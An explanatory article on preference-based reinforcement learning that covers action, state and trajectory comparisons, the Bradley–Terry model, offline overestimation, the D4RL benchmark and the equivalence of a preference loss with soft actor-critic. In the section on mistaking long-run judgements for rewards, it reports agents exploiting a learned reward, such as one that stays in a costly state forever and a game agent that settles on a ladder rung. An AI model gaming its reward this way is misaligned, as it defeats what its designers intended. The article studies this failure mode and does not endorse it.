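# Learning from a small number of human action comparisons in reinforcement learning

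## Comparing two actions, and why answers are scarce

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program makes a series of decisions and tries to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is usually a number that the designers have programmed in. An expert can also guide the program by comparing two actions it could take in the same situation and saying which is better.

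Suppose a patient with sepsis has falling blood pressure. A program that recommends treatment presents an intensive-care doctor with two options, more intravenous fluid or a drug that narrows the blood vessels, and the doctor picks the drug. That answer ranks two treatments for one patient at one moment. It doesn't show how much better the drug is, or whether a third treatment would be better than both. No hospital will let its doctors answer a million such questions, so the program has to learn from a few answers.

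### States, actions and values

A state is the situation in which the program, called the agent, must choose. Here it consists of the patient's vital signs, test results and treatment so far. An action is anything the agent can do in that state. Each action brings a reward, which may be zero for most of the treatment and large at discharge, and leads to a new state. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. The standard goal, as stated in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), is to find the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t and γ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1.

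Since a good action may pay off only much later, algorithms work with Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the total future reward expected after taking it in a given state and then following a stated policy. Q-values obey a recursion:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (average of Q(s′, a′))

Here s is the state, a is the action, r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action the policy takes there. The value of a decision is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next decision. The equation lets an algorithm estimate long-run values from single steps of experience, but it also lets errors in one estimate spread to others.

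An action preference is a judgement that one of two actions is better in the same state. A query is one request to an expert for such a judgement, and the action the expert picks is the preferred action. The expert may be a person or a simulated expert, which is a program that usually answers by comparing the two actions' Q-values from a previously trained value function.

### From values to answers

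People who compare two nearly equal options do not always give the same answer. The usual way to allow for this is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and makes the chance of each answer a logistic function of the difference in value:

P(expert prefers a to b in state s) = 1 / (1 + e^−[Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)])

If the drug has a Q-value of 4 and the fluid a Q-value of 3, the difference is 1. Since e^−1 is about 0.37, the doctor prefers the drug with probability 1/1.37, or about 73 per cent. A difference of 3 raises the probability to 95 per cent, and a difference of 0.1 lowers it to between 52 and 53 per cent.

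The formula uses only the difference between the two values. Adding ten to both changes no answer, so a learner cannot work out from comparisons how good either treatment is in absolute terms. The scale of the differences does matter. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries*, keep all differences between −1 and 1. On that scale, an expert who follows the plain logistic curve errs at least 27 per cent of the time, even on the easiest question. Their framework also allows a linear link, under which a difference of 1 makes the answer certain. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, list a version that multiplies the difference by a number that sets how sharply the expert distinguishes the two treatments. A learner who sees only the answers cannot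 tell whether the expert is careful and the differences are small, or the expert is careless and the differences are large.

The model also assumes that every action has a value. No set of values fits an expert who prefers a to b, b to c and c to a. Sekhari and colleagues assume such cycles don't occur. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, 2026) drops this assumption and scores each option by its chance of being preferred to another drawn at random, which is defined however inconsistent the preferences are.

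### Comparing actions, states or whole trajectories

Wirth and colleagues classify preferences by what the expert compares, which largely determines whether the expert or the algorithm has the harder task. With action preferences, the expert does. The doctor comparing the fluid with the drug has to predict how the patient will fare after each. The algorithm's task is simple. If "better" means better in the long run, which an answer may not make clear, then the best policy is to take the most preferred action in every state. The algorithm only has to generalise to states the expert wasn't asked about.

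A state preference is a judgment about which of two states is better, as when a doctor decides which of two patients is in the better position. Formally, preferring the first state means that some action available in it is better than every action available in the second. The doctor no longer has to compare treatments but still has to forecast outcomes. The algorithm can easily turn the answer into a policy if it has a model of which actions lead to which states.

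The third possibility is to compare trajectories, which are whole sequences of states and actions, such as the complete records of two stays in intensive care. This form is the most widely used and the easiest for the expert, who can look at how each case turned out. But the algorithm then has to work out which of the many decisions in a record explain the expert's preference. Both records also need to start from the same condition, because otherwise the expert may prefer one for its healthier patient rather than its better care. Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could handle this problem.

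Action preferences and trajectory preferences are not interchangeable in practice, even though an action preference is formally a preference between two one-step trajectories. Tsuchiya and colleagues study settings such as a recommendation page, where the pair of items shown affects the user's next situation. They point out that learning from comparisons within a state and learning from comparisons of trajectories do not directly reduce to each other.

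Sekhari and colleagues favour action comparisons because people find them much easier than naming the exact best action. The view that action preferences are demanding comes from a paper that compares them with a different task, judging finished cases. For example, choosing between two treatments is easier than finding the best of all possible treatments, but harder than judging two finished cases.

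Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues introduced action preferences to reinforcement learning. In *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012), they objected that numerical rewards are often arbitrary. An earlier medical study, for example, had scored a patient's death at −60. They saw annotated chess games as a more natural kind of feedback, since a commentator marks a move as good or bad without giving it a number. Their experiments used action comparisons in a policy iteration algorithm, but the preferences came from simulated continuations, not from people.

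### Learning from a fixed dataset

An expert's comparison is most useful when the agent cannot try both actions itself, as in medicine or driving, where a trial can kill someone. Offline reinforcement learning avoids that risk by learning a policy from a fixed dataset, without interacting with the environment. Each step in the dataset records a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state, and the actions were chosen by doctors, drivers or earlier programs.

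For each state in the log, the dataset action is the one the log records, and the policy action is the one the current policy would take. The policy action may be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the actions the dataset contains for similar states. Its estimated value is then unreliable, and the way algorithms learn inflates unreliable estimates.

To update the Q-value of a dataset action, the algorithm adds the recorded reward to the discounted Q-value of the policy action in the next state. If that policy action is out-of-distribution, its estimate may be too high or too low. These errors do not cancel, because the policy selects the action with the highest estimate. For example, suppose three treatments are all truly worth 5 in some state. Two appear often in the dataset and have estimates of 4.9 and 5.1. The third never appears, and its estimate happens to be 8, so the policy selects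 it. With no immediate reward and a discount factor of 0.99, the action that led to this state is then estimated at 7.9, although its true value is just under 5. The next round of updates carries the error one step further back.

An agent free to act would try the third treatment, see the disappointing result and lower its estimate. Levine and colleagues explain that an agent learning offline cannot make this correction, and its errors accumulate with each round of training. They reproduce an experiment from a 2019 paper by Aviral Kumar and colleagues, in which a standard algorithm was trained offline to make a simulated animal run. Performance first rose, then fell sharply as training went on. More data did not generally prevent the fall, so ordinary overfitting does not explain it. When the data come from a policy that picked actions uniformly at random, no action is out-of-distribution,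 and standard algorithms can do very well without any safeguard. This supports the explanation that the fall comes from uncorrected errors about out-of-distribution actions.

During training, only unfamiliar actions cause trouble. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that the updates never evaluate a state outside the dataset, although the finished policy may well meet such states in use. *A Conservative Q-Learning approach for handling distribution shift in sepsis treatment strategies* (2022) links overestimation to treatments that the records seldom or never contain, as with severely ill patients who have high SOFA scores, a measure of organ failure. The problem has persisted through several generations of algorithms, and *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still traces overestimation to the mismatch between the learned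 policy and the one that produced the data.

A query can supply some of the missing correction without anyone trying the action. In *Boosting Offline Reinforcement Learning with Action Preference Query*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) ask the expert to compare the action in the dataset with the one the policy chooses. If the expert prefers the dataset action, a high value estimate for the policy's action is suspect.

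### The D4RL benchmark

The experiments of Yang and colleagues, like many in offline reinforcement learning, use a benchmark known as D4RL. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, paired fixed datasets, typically of a million steps, with simulators in which researchers can test the finished policy. Three groups of tasks come up often:

- Gym-MuJoCo tasks make simulated bodies run, walk or hop. The name of a dataset describes its source: "random" data come from an untrained policy, "medium" data from a partly trained one, and "medium-expert" data are half expert and half worse.
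- In AntMaze, a four-legged robot must reach a goal in a maze and earns a reward only on arrival. Many of the recorded journeys run between other points, so a method has to stitch pieces of them together.
- Adroit gives a simulated robotic hand jobs such as twirling a pen. Its smallest datasets hold 25 human demonstrations per task.

Raw scores on these tasks have different units, so Fu and colleagues convert them:

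normalised score = 100 × (score − random score) / (expert score − random score)

An agent that acts at random gets 0, and one that matches the reference expert gets 100. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which still uses the benchmark, lists the random and expert reference scores for HalfCheetah, a running task, as −280.18 and 12,135. A policy that scores 5,000 on this task therefore has a normalised score of 42.5. For AntMaze, the same paper counts how often the robot reaches the goal in 100 attempts, so a score of 50 means it succeeds in about half of them.

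The "expert" score is defined differently in each benchmark. In Gym-MuJoCo, it comes from an agent trained with a standard algorithm. In Adroit, it comes from a policy that first imitated people and then improved by reinforcement learning. In AntMaze, it is an estimate of the highest possible score. Agents can exceed the first two, and Yang and colleagues report a score of about 111 on one walking task. An average over all the tasks therefore mixes running speeds with success rates, and a ten-point gain means different things in different tasks.

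### Why answers are scarce

A computer can simulate another thousand trajectories without human help, but each answer from a human expert takes up that person's time. Wirth and colleagues complain that many algorithms ignore this difference. Sekhari and colleagues give the example of InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on only about 30,000 pieces of human feedback, while the underlying model was trained on an internet-scale body of text.

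The number of possible questions has no practical limit. A dataset of a million steps contains a million states to ask about. As the policy changes during training, its action in each state also changes, which changes the pair of actions the expert would have to compare.

Researchers respond to the scarcity of answers in two ways, and published results are hard to compare without knowing which one a paper uses. The first is to set a query budget, which fixes the number of queries the learner may make. Yang and colleagues set theirs at 100,000, to match the 100,000 steps of real interaction they allow the rival methods. On a dataset of a million steps, that is one query for every ten steps, and it is more than three times the amount of human feedback used for InstructGPT. So many queries were feasible because the expert was simulated. When the budget is fixed, researchers measure success by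 the score the policy reaches.

The second response is to make as few queries as possible, without fixing the number in advance. The algorithm of Sekhari and colleagues keeps every model of the expert's preferences that is consistent with the answers so far, and queries the expert only when those models imply different best actions. The number of queries depends on the gap, which is the difference in value between the best and second-best actions in a state. Halving the smallest gap roughly quadruples their upper bound on the number of queries.

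A learner with this second aim has to decide when to stop asking. Under a fixed budget, stopping early has no benefit, so the only difficulty is choosing which pairs of actions to compare.

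## What the expert's answer means

An expert who calls one action better than another may mean that it brings a higher immediate reward, a higher total reward if the expert makes all the later decisions, or a higher total reward if the learner makes them.

Suppose an agent can go left or right. Going left gives a reward of 2 and ends the task. Going right gives no immediate reward but leads to a difficult manoeuvre, which gives a reward of 10 if it succeeds and −10 if it fails. For an expert who succeeds 95 per cent of the time, going right has an expected reward of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9. For a learner who succeeds half the time, the expected reward is 0.

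| Meaning of "better" | Left | Right | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher immediate reward | 2 | 0 | Left |
| Higher value if the expert acts afterwards | 2 | 9 | Right |
| Higher value if the learner acts afterwards | 2 | 0 | Left |

Right is the better choice for anyone who succeeds more than 60 per cent of the time, so the answer in the last row changes as the learner improves. For now, the immediate reading and the learner-based reading predict the same answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, both give it a probability of 88 per cent, so we cannot tell from this query which reading the expert has in mind.

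Theoretical work usually assumes that the expert takes over after the compared action. In Sekhari and colleagues' model, the expert has its own policy and ranks actions by their Q-values under that policy. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, assume that people compare Q-values under the optimal policy, which means assuming a perfect expert. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same model.

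People also seem to take the learner's past performance into account when they judge an action. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing green squares. They told each worker that the dog was bad, alright or good at the task, and showed two episodes to match. In the third episode, every dog took the same route, which was safe but longer than necessary. On a scale from −50 to 50, workers who had seen a bad dog gave the first step of this route an average of 9.8. The average was −18.3 among workers who had seen an alright dog and −10.8 among those who had seen a good one.

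These were ratings of single actions, and a comparison would remove part of the effect. Such a rating measures an action against the learner's usual behaviour in that state. When an expert compares two actions in the same state, this baseline is the same for both and cancels out. The comparison still depends on how the learner behaves afterwards, because the learner may handle the situation that follows one action better than the situation that follows the other.

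That difference can make the result the expert would reach a poor guide for the learner. Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, study programs that make a series of linked predictions, such as labelling each word of a sentence. In one constructed example, the teacher would finish with a loss of 1 after the first option and slightly more than 1 after the second, so the first looks better. But the learner cannot tell apart the situations that follow the two options, so it has to act the same way in both, and it does far worse after the first. Chang and colleagues recommend letting the teacher finish some trials and the learner finish others. Having only the learner finish them would ignore what the teacher knows and leave a much harder learning problem.

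An algorithm that misinterprets the expert's answers may not learn at all. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) reports that in tests by MacGlashan and colleagues with simulated feedback, convergence depended critically on whether the feedback matched what the algorithm assumed it meant.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

Even when the learner knows what "better" means, the expert's answers rank the actions within each state but do not show which states are better. Suppose two treatments have Q-values of 9 and 8 for a recovering patient, and −40 and −41 for a dying one. The doctor prefers the first treatment with the same probability, 73 per cent, in both cases, because the probability depends only on the difference between the two Q-values. Adding a constant to every Q-value in a state therefore changes no answer, and the constant can differ from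 state to state.

This is enough for choosing actions. As Sekhari and colleagues point out, the learner can identify the action with the highest Q-value without knowing that value. It is not enough for recovering the reward. Take any function c that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward r(s, a) with

r(s, a) + c(s) − γ × (average of c(s′))

Every Q-value in state s then rises by c(s), and the expert's answers stay the same. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) notes that more than one reward can generally explain the same set of feedback. In 2000, researchers had already observed this about learning from demonstrations.

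An expert who never errs reveals even less. If three actions are worth 5, 4 and 0, such an expert gives the same answers as if they were worth 5, 4.9 and 4.8. The learner finds out how the actions rank but not whether choosing the wrong one would be serious.

Noisy answers carry information about the size of the difference between two actions, if the learner models the noise correctly. If a doctor prefers the drug to the fluid in 73 of 100 independent answers, the logistic curve implies a difference of ln(73/27), or about 1. Sekhari and colleagues also allow a linear link, in which the probability of preferring the drug is (1 + difference)/2. That link implies a difference of 0.46. Even if the logistic curve is correct, sampling error leaves the difference between about 0.6 and 1.5 after 100 answers. A learner limited to a small number of queries cannot query one pair a hundred times, so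 it has to combine answers from similar states.

The size of the difference in value is also hard to estimate when the expert is nearly certain. Under the logistic curve, a 99 per cent preference implies a difference of 4.6, and a 99.9 per cent preference implies 6.9. If the expert gives the same answer every time, the answers set no upper limit on the difference. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) points out that one language-model response often dominates another completely, which the Bradley–Terry model can represent only with a very large difference in value.

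### How a learner can surpass its expert

A learner that copies an expert's actions has no reason to do better than the expert. A learner that follows the expert's comparisons can do better, as Sekhari and colleagues prove for an expert who ranks actions by its own future behaviour. Their argument has four steps:

1. The expert ranks actions by their true Q-values under its own policy.
2. With enough answers, the learner finds the top-ranked action in every state it visits.
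3. The expert's usual action is among those ranked, so the top-ranked action is at least as good. It is strictly better wherever the expert does not act on its own ranking.
4. These improvements add up over the whole task.

The last step uses a standard result, the performance difference lemma. The advantage of an action is its Q-value under the expert's policy minus the value of following that policy from the same state. The learner's expected total then equals the expert's total plus the sum of the advantages of the learner's actions, averaged over the states the learner visits.

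Suppose the expert in the earlier example always goes left out of caution and so collects 2. When asked to compare the two actions, the expert still prefers right, because it would succeed at the manoeuvre 95 per cent of the time. Going right therefore has an advantage of 9 − 2 = 7. A learner that follows the expert's advice and performs the manoeuvre equally well collects 9. A learner that follows the advice but succeeds only half the time loses 9 at the manoeuvre and ends with 2 + 7 − 9 = 0, which is less than it would get by going left. The second step of the argument therefore has to hold for later decisions as well as the first choice.

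Theorem 4 of Sekhari and colleagues uses this to bound regret, which here means how far the learner falls short of the expert over T episodes. The bound is the loss from learning, which grows roughly as √T at worst, minus a term called Adv_T. Adv_T is the sum of the largest available advantage in each state the learner visits, and it is never negative. If the learner keeps meeting states in which the expert acts badly, Adv_T grows in proportion to T, so the learner eventually overtakes the expert. DAgger, an imitation algorithm in which the expert names the right action, has no such guarantee, however poor the expert is. Earlier algorithms that could surpass an expert required both the expert's actions and the rewards.

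The result does not guarantee the best possible policy, because the ranking still assumes that the expert acts afterwards. An expert who would succeed at the manoeuvre only 20 per cent of the time values going right at −6 and so prefers left. A learner that could succeed 95 per cent of the time would follow that advice and never discover that going right was worth 9 for it.

The argument fails at its first step if the expert misjudges its own future. Suppose the expert believes it would succeed 95 per cent of the time but would really succeed only 55 per cent. Right is then worth 1, yet the expert prefers it to left. A learner that follows the answer and matches the expert's real skill collects 1 instead of 2. More queries do not help, since every answer contains the same mistake. If each of the expert's value estimates is wrong by at most ε, the action it prefers may be worse than the alternative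 by up to 2ε. Over H decisions, the learner could collect up to 2εH less than the expert.

Such misjudgements are likely where people most want help. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) observe that people build AI systems partly to make decisions they cannot make well themselves. Their remedy applies to comparisons of partial trajectories, which stop before the task ends. They model an answer as the sum of the rewards in the trajectory and the person's estimate of what will follow, and they fit the two parts separately. For example, a chess player may prefer lines that capture the queen only because they seem likely to win. The method can attribute this preference to a belief about winning, so the learner can keep the goal and discard the belief if it is false.

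Comparisons of single actions give this method very little information. Each answer depends on the immediate reward plus the estimate of what follows, so it provides evidence only about their sum.

### Mistaking a long-run judgement for a reward

A common way to learn from human preferences is to fit a reward function to the expert's answers and then train a policy to maximize the total reward. This assumes that the expert compares actions by their immediate reward. If the expert already considered future reward when answering, the algorithm counts that future reward twice.

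The result can be as bad as possible. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a task with three states. The reward is zero in a waiting state, −1 per step in a middle state, and large in a goal state. The agent can reach the goal only through the middle state. After the goal, it returns to the waiting state, where it usually stays for a long time. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single moves from the same state by their long-run value, and the comparisons link all the states, the fitted reward for each state equals that state's value plus a constant.

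Suppose the goal pays 20 and the agent has a one-in-fifteen chance of leaving the waiting state at each step. If the waiting state has a value of 0, the middle state has a value of 16.8 and the goal 18.9. An agent that receives these values as rewards earns 16.8 per step by staying in the middle state forever, but only about 2.1 per step by going round as intended. It therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest any policy can get. The intended behaviour would have earned a true reward of about 1.1 per step.

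Marklund and colleagues see the same mechanism in a 2018 experiment with Atari games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent had to pass a ladder to reach a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) reaches the milder conclusion that mistaking the fitted function for a reward does no harm when that function is the optimal advantage. The optimal advantage is an action's Q-value under the optimal policy minus the value of the state, so the best action in every state scores 0 and all others score less. An agent that treats these scores as rewards can never total more than 0, and it reaches 0 only by always taking a best action.

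The two fitted functions differ only by a constant in each state. In the harmless case, the value of the state has been subtracted, so no state is attractive in itself. Without that subtraction, the agent settles wherever the value is high. Comparisons within a state do not determine this constant, so the expert's answers alone cannot guarantee the harmless case.

Knox and colleagues also tested what happens when the learner has only an approximation of the optimal advantage and uses it as a reward. The outcome depends on loops, which are sequences of actions that return to their starting state. If some loop has a positive total reward, the agent keeps circling instead of finishing. If every loop's total is negative, the agent heads for the exit even when it should carry on. They compared this approach with simply taking the action with the highest learned advantage, in 1,080 runs on 90 small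 grid worlds with simulated preferences. The two approaches performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of these, the better one could be predicted from the sign of the best loop's total and whether the task should end.

When the expert's answers are about the long run, it is safer for the agent to take the action with the highest learned advantage. The unknown constant does not change which action ranks highest in a state, and the agent needs no second round of reinforcement learning.

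### Actions versus whole trajectories

Comparisons of complete trajectories avoid much of this ambiguity because the expert can see how each one ended, which a clip that stops partway doesn't show. Knox and colleagues show that if two trajectories start in the same state and run to the end, and each action has a deterministic outcome, comparing their rewards gives the same preference as comparing the quality of their decisions.

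Comparing whole trajectories makes credit assignment harder, which is the problem of working out which decisions made the difference. A preference between two 50-step trajectories is evidence about the difference between two sums of 50 rewards, while an action preference concerns one decision. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives an extreme example, using outcome scores instead of comparisons. If a failure wipes out all later rewards, a trajectory that fails at the third step can receive the same score as one that makes small progress throughout, whereas feedback on each step would immediately distinguish them.

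Zhan and colleagues argue that action comparisons also need fewer answers. Their bounds on the number of queries grow with the square of this factor:

2 + e^x + e^−x

For trajectory comparisons, x is the largest total reward a trajectory can have. For action comparisons, x is the largest absolute value of the optimal advantage, which is roughly the most reward that a single wrong action can lose. The factor is the reciprocal of the logistic curve's slope. Where the curve is nearly flat, a large change in the difference in value barely changes the expert's answers, so the learner needs many answers to measure that difference.

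In a task with 100 steps that each give a reward of up to 1, the largest total is 100 and the factor is about 3 × 10^43. If the agent can recover from any single mistake and lose at most 3 in total reward, the factor for action comparisons is about 22. The benefit depends on that ability to recover. In driving or intensive care, one wrong action can lose nearly all the reward, which makes the two factors close. The action-comparison result also assumes that the expert knows the optimal Q-values, up to the noise in the answers.

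Later work has narrowed the gap. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves a bound for trajectory preferences that depends on how well the data cover individual states and actions. Most earlier bounds depended on coverage of whole trajectories, a much stricter requirement. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* presents the first algorithm for learning from preferences between responses whose data needs do not grow exponentially with the scale of the reward, which earlier researchers had conjectured might be unavoidable. The figure of 10^43 therefore reflects the limits of particular algorithms and proofs, and is a weak reason for preferring action comparisons. The better reason is that each answer concerns a single decision, though the answer is useful only if the expert can forecast the decision's consequences.

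### Cyclic and changing preferences

All of this assumes that each action has a value for the expert to judge. If the expert's preferences are cyclic, no such values exist, and there may be no action that beats all the others.

Tsuchiya and colleagues instead use the Borda score, which is the chance that the expert prefers an action to one chosen at random, possibly itself. Suppose the expert prefers a to b 90 per cent of the time, b to c 60 per cent of the time and c to a 60 per cent of the time. If comparing an action with itself counts as an even chance, a scores 0.6, c scores 0.5 and b scores 0.4. The method picks a, although the expert usually prefers c to a.

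A Borda winner always exists, but it can lose to another action head to head, even when the preferences contain no cycle. If a beats both b and c 51 per cent of the time and b always beats c, then b has the highest score, because its wins over c outweigh its narrow losses to a. The score also depends on which other actions are available.

Tsuchiya and colleagues let the preferences change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, as long as the changes do not respond to what the learner does. They measure regret against the best single policy in hindsight and prove that it must grow as T^(2/3) over T episodes, whereas regret in Sekhari and colleagues' work grows at most as √T. To halve the average regret per episode, the learner therefore needs eight times as many episodes, rather than four times as many. Regret grows faster partly because the comparisons that would identify the best action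 may lead to worse states for the rest of the episode.

Their framework also assumes one of the three meanings of "better", because it turns each Borda score into an immediate loss and adds the losses over the episode. This suits a recommendation page where a click shows which item the user wants now. If users chose items with later pages in mind, the sum would count the losses on those pages twice.

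### A whole response as one action

When a person compares two replies from a language model to the same prompt, the state is the conversation so far and each reply is an action. The model produces a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the person's answer is also a preference between two trajectories, each a long sequence of tokens. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, it gave the model a single score for the whole reply at the final token, so the person's answer does not directly credit any particular word.

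Knox and colleagues find it puzzling that developers train chatbots as if nothing followed each reply, even though conversations have many turns. This amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0. If the fitted scores are immediate rewards, the training ignores the rest of the conversation. If people instead judge each reply by its long-run effect, the scores are advantages, and the same code is correct to choose the reply with the highest score.

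The favourable interpretation requires people to think ahead. Suppose a user asks for help with a tax return without naming a country. One reply guesses the country and gives instructions, and the other asks which country. The guess may look more useful immediately, but the question is better if the model will make good use of the user's answer. As in the choice between left and right, a person comparing the replies has to decide how competent the model will be on the next turn. Knox and colleagues cite evidence that people's preferences fit the long-run model better, but it comes from short trajectory segments, not conversations.

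Treating a reply as one action also makes the set of actions enormous. An agent at a junction has a few options, so an expert could compare them all, but no query budget could cover every possible reply to a prompt. Even a perfectly reliable expert therefore identifies only the best of the replies shown.

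## Changing a policy directly from comparisons

A learner can learn a policy from comparisons without first fitting a reward to them, which rules out treating a judgement about an action's long-run consequences as a reward. The simplest method is to learn which action ranks highest in each state.

### Ranking the actions in each state

Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, introduced an algorithm of this kind, and Fürnkranz and colleagues developed it further in their 2012 paper. It works as follows:

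1. Start with a random policy and pick a sample of states.
2. In each state, compare pairs of actions. To compare two actions, simulate each of them several times, let the current policy act afterwards, and see which does better.
3. If the difference is statistically significant, record the preferred action.
4. Train a ranker on these records. A ranker is a model that predicts which of two actions would be preferred in a given state.
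5. Let the new policy take the ranker's top choice in every state, and repeat from step 2.

Here "better" means better if the learner acts afterwards, so old answers can become wrong as the policy changes.

The ranker has a separate classifier for every pair of actions. In a given state, each classifier splits one vote between its two actions. Suppose the options are the drug, the fluid and waiting, and the votes are 0.7 to 0.3 for the drug over the fluid, 0.6 to 0.4 for the drug over waiting, and 0.8 to 0.2 for waiting over the fluid. The drug wins with 1.3 votes, against 1.2 for waiting and 0.5 for the fluid. Three actions need three classifiers and 17 actions need 136, so the design does not suit a continuous range of doses.

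An older form of policy iteration trained a classifier to predict the best action. It could learn from a state only if one action was significantly better than all the others. If two treatments were equally good and both far better than a third, the older method discarded the state, but the preference-based method keeps two comparisons from it.

Fürnkranz and colleagues tested how much this matters on two standard tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving a car out of a steep valley, with 3, 5, 9 or 17 actions available. As the number of actions grew, the older method found a successful policy less often, while the preference-based method's best success rate hardly changed. They also trained the ranker on only the comparisons involving the best action. Its success rate fell too, so the benefit came from comparisons among the other actions.

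In another of their experiments, the algorithm compared one random pair of actions in each state instead of comparing all of them. It did about as well for the same number of recorded preferences. Comparing all the actions in a state reduces the simulation needed per comparison, because simulating five actions yields up to ten comparisons. With a human expert, each of those ten comparisons requires a separate query, so the learner may as well spread a limited number of queries over many states.

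Comparisons can also handle outcomes that people don't want to put on a single scale. In a chemotherapy simulation by Fürnkranz and colleagues, the policy chose one of four doses each month for six months. They preferred one course of treatment to another if its patient survived and the other patient died. If both survived, they preferred a course only if it was at least as good as the other on both peak toxicity and final tumour size. Otherwise, the algorithm recorded no preference. On 200 new simulated patients, the learned policy had a lower death rate than any fixed dose or random dosing. But the algorithm compared ten pairs of simulated treatment courses for each of the six pairs of doses, so each state required 60 comparisons, far too many to ask of a doctor.

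*Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, objects to preferring whichever policy wins more often, because this rule can produce cycles even when every outcome has a clear rank. Suppose each of three treatments has three equally likely outcomes, scored from 1 to 9. Treatment A can score 2, 4 or 9, B can score 1, 6 or 8, and C can score 3, 5 or 7. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in five of nine possible pairings. Fürnkranz and colleagues' formal definition avoids such cycles, under some technical conditions, by requiring the better policy to be at least as likely to reach every level of outcome. The objection still applies to their chemotherapy experiment, which used a sign test, which only counts wins.

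### Treating the policy's probabilities as scores

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, use no separate ranker. Their algorithm, the Dual-Feedback Actor or DFA, predicts the expert's answers from the policy itself. If the policy takes action a with probability π(a|s), DFA predicts that the expert prefers a to b with probability

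P(a over b) = π(a|s)^α / [π(a|s)^α + π(b|s)^α]

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. This is the Bradley–Terry model with α × log π in place of the Q-value:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−α[log π(a|s) − log π(b|s)])

Training minimises the average of −log P(preferred action over rejected action) across the expert's answers. Suppose α is 1 and the policy gives the fluid a probability of 0.6 and the drug 0.2. The policy predicts that the doctor will choose the drug with probability 0.2/(0.6 + 0.2), or 25 per cent. If the doctor chooses the drug, the loss is −log 0.25, or about 1.39, and training raises the drug's probability relative to the fluid's. An answer the policy already predicts with near certainty hardly changes the policy.

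Khorasani and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier method for language models used the same loss with a penalty for moving away from the original model. They study the loss without the penalty and prove that, under certain assumptions, it leads to the same policy as soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that learns from rewards.

SAC adds a bonus to the reward for acting unpredictably, so that the agent keeps trying different actions. The bonus is λ times the entropy of the policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability. A soft-optimal Q-value is the total of future rewards and bonuses expected after an action, if the agent then follows the policy that maximises this total. The theorem assumes that the expert follows the Bradley–Terry model on these values, with each difference multiplied by β, a number that measures how consistently the expert chooses the better action.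 If P* is the resulting probability that the expert prefers a to b, the result follows in four steps:

1. For a given pair, the expected loss is −P* log P − (1 − P*) log(1 − P). It is smallest when the policy's prediction P equals the expert's true probability P*.
2. Both probabilities come from the same logistic curve, so they are equal exactly when α[log π(a|s) − log π(b|s)] = β[Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)].
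3. This holds for every pair at once if log π(a|s) equals βQ(s, a)/α plus a constant that is the same for all actions in the state. No other policy satisfies all the equations.
4. The probabilities must sum to 1, which fixes the constant.

The loss therefore has a single minimum, at

π(a|s) = e^(βQ(s, a)/α) / (sum of e^(βQ(s, b)/α) over all actions b)

If three actions have Q-values of 1, 0.5 and 0, with β = 2 and α = 1, the exponentials are e² = 7.39, e¹ = 2.72 and e⁰ = 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The expert prefers the first action to the second 73 per cent of the time, and when the policy takes one of those two actions, it also takes the first 73 per cent of the time. Doubling α to 2 would make the probabilities more even, at about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19.

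This is also SAC's policy when λ = α/β, which is 0.5 in the example. The two policies match only if the expert includes the bonus for acting unpredictably later on when judging which action is better, which is unusual. A doctor who compares treatments by expected recovery, for example, leaves that bonus out. The formula still holds with the doctor's own Q-values, but it no longer gives SAC's policy.

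### What a small budget does to the theorem

The theorem assumes that queries sample all pairs of actions uniformly and that the policy is tabular, meaning it stores a separate probability for each action in each state. The theorem also uses the expert's true probabilities, which a learner could know only after asking about each pair many times.

Pairs don't have to be sampled uniformly if the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, because one policy then satisfies the equations for all pairs, however often each pair comes up. The compared pairs only need to link all the actions, as when the expert compares a with b and b with c. Khorasani and colleagues suggest giving rare pairs more weight in training to imitate uniform sampling, but weighting can't make up for pairs that the expert never compared.

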